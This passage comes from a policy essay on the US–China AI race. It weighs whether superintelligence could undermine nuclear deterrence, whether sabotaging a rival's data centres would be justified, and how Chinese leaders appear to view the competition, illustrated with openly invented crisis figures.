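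The figures are invented, but the worry is serious. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think coding agents may already show the early stages of AI improving AI (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Generous and colleagues suggest that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, and that fear of such a lead could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure.

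The best argument for resilience is that a country does not have to keep up with a rival's AI research if it can still do unacceptable damage in return. A few surviving submarines with a valid order could be enough. A rival that was 90 times better at research would still have to build, test and deploy its weapons. It might also struggle to keep its discoveries secret, since some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether any country could gain a decisive lead, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

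Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the country that reaches advanced AI first may not stay ahead, because accidents and misuse will offset some of the benefits. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to such incidents, while a more careful country starts two years later, gains 10 and loses only 1. Six years after the leader started, each would have 36 units, and the careful country would then move ahead. This advantage helps only in a long competition, and not if the leader can use its first two years to disarm everyone else.

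The case for resilience is weakest against cyber attack, because attackers don't need factories to produce software, while defenders might need years to replace vulnerable equipment. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They favour preparing many different ways to retaliate that do not share a weakness, though they admit this could start an arms race. Whatever method they chose, leaders would have to begin long before they received a report like the one in the invented crisis.

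Specialists also disagree about whether speed is itself dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. The invented crisis illustrates the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but a hurried race would probably also be secretive, which would make the transparency she wants hard to achieve.

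### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Much of the case for early sabotage depends on the idea that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences and devastating cyber weapons. Others fear that AI could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, making a disarming first strike possible.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection edited by RAND and Perry World House, does not believe that AI will enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Either would be enormously complicated, and nobody could test it realistically. The nuclear power could use decoys, move forces at random, disconnect systems from networks and add other ways of delivering weapons. If he is right, even a country with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely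 invade a nuclear-armed rival.

An attacker should hesitate even if it is very likely to destroy any single submarine. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one before it fires. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per submarine it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives and destroys several cities.

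That calculation assumes the attacker has to deal with the submarines one at a time. An attack on command could stop all ten from firing at once if their crews need an order from higher command to fire. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing about weapons than about the orders that release them. Disconnected networks and alternative radio links can protect the orders too, but only if governments pay for them. An attacker could not rehearse this kind of strike either, although players in the war game on nuclear command trusted an untested cyber weapon anyway.

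Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too confident. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason for humility, but it gives planners little to prepare for. More usefully, they also argue that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller similarly stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do.

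Fearon's argument could change the president's decision more than better spying could. If a finished system had a 20% chance of being decisive rather than 80%, the agencies' 60% estimate would fall to 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. The most harm that sabotage could do and still be justified would drop from 30% of the harm from a decisive system to 7.5%. Even proof that the rival was weeks from finishing would raise that limit only to 10%. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine social cohesion, and attacking another great power's data centres would not prevent either.

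### How China appears to see the race

All three strategies depend on how Chinese leaders would react, but evidence about their views is thin and mostly second-hand. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic stakes as well as American analysts do. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. According to these reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They also see long-term benefits in open models, which may be less powerful but could spread Chinese influence.

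Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. American policy is also inconsistent. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while his administration has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

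Public statements reveal little about what Chinese military planners expect in private, and a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might also start racing because Americans keep saying it already is. But if these accounts are right and the rival in the invented crisis were China, its leaders might not know they were close to crossing any line. They would probably see sabotage of their data centres as an unprovoked attack, and the president would need a way to explain the sabotage before they responded.
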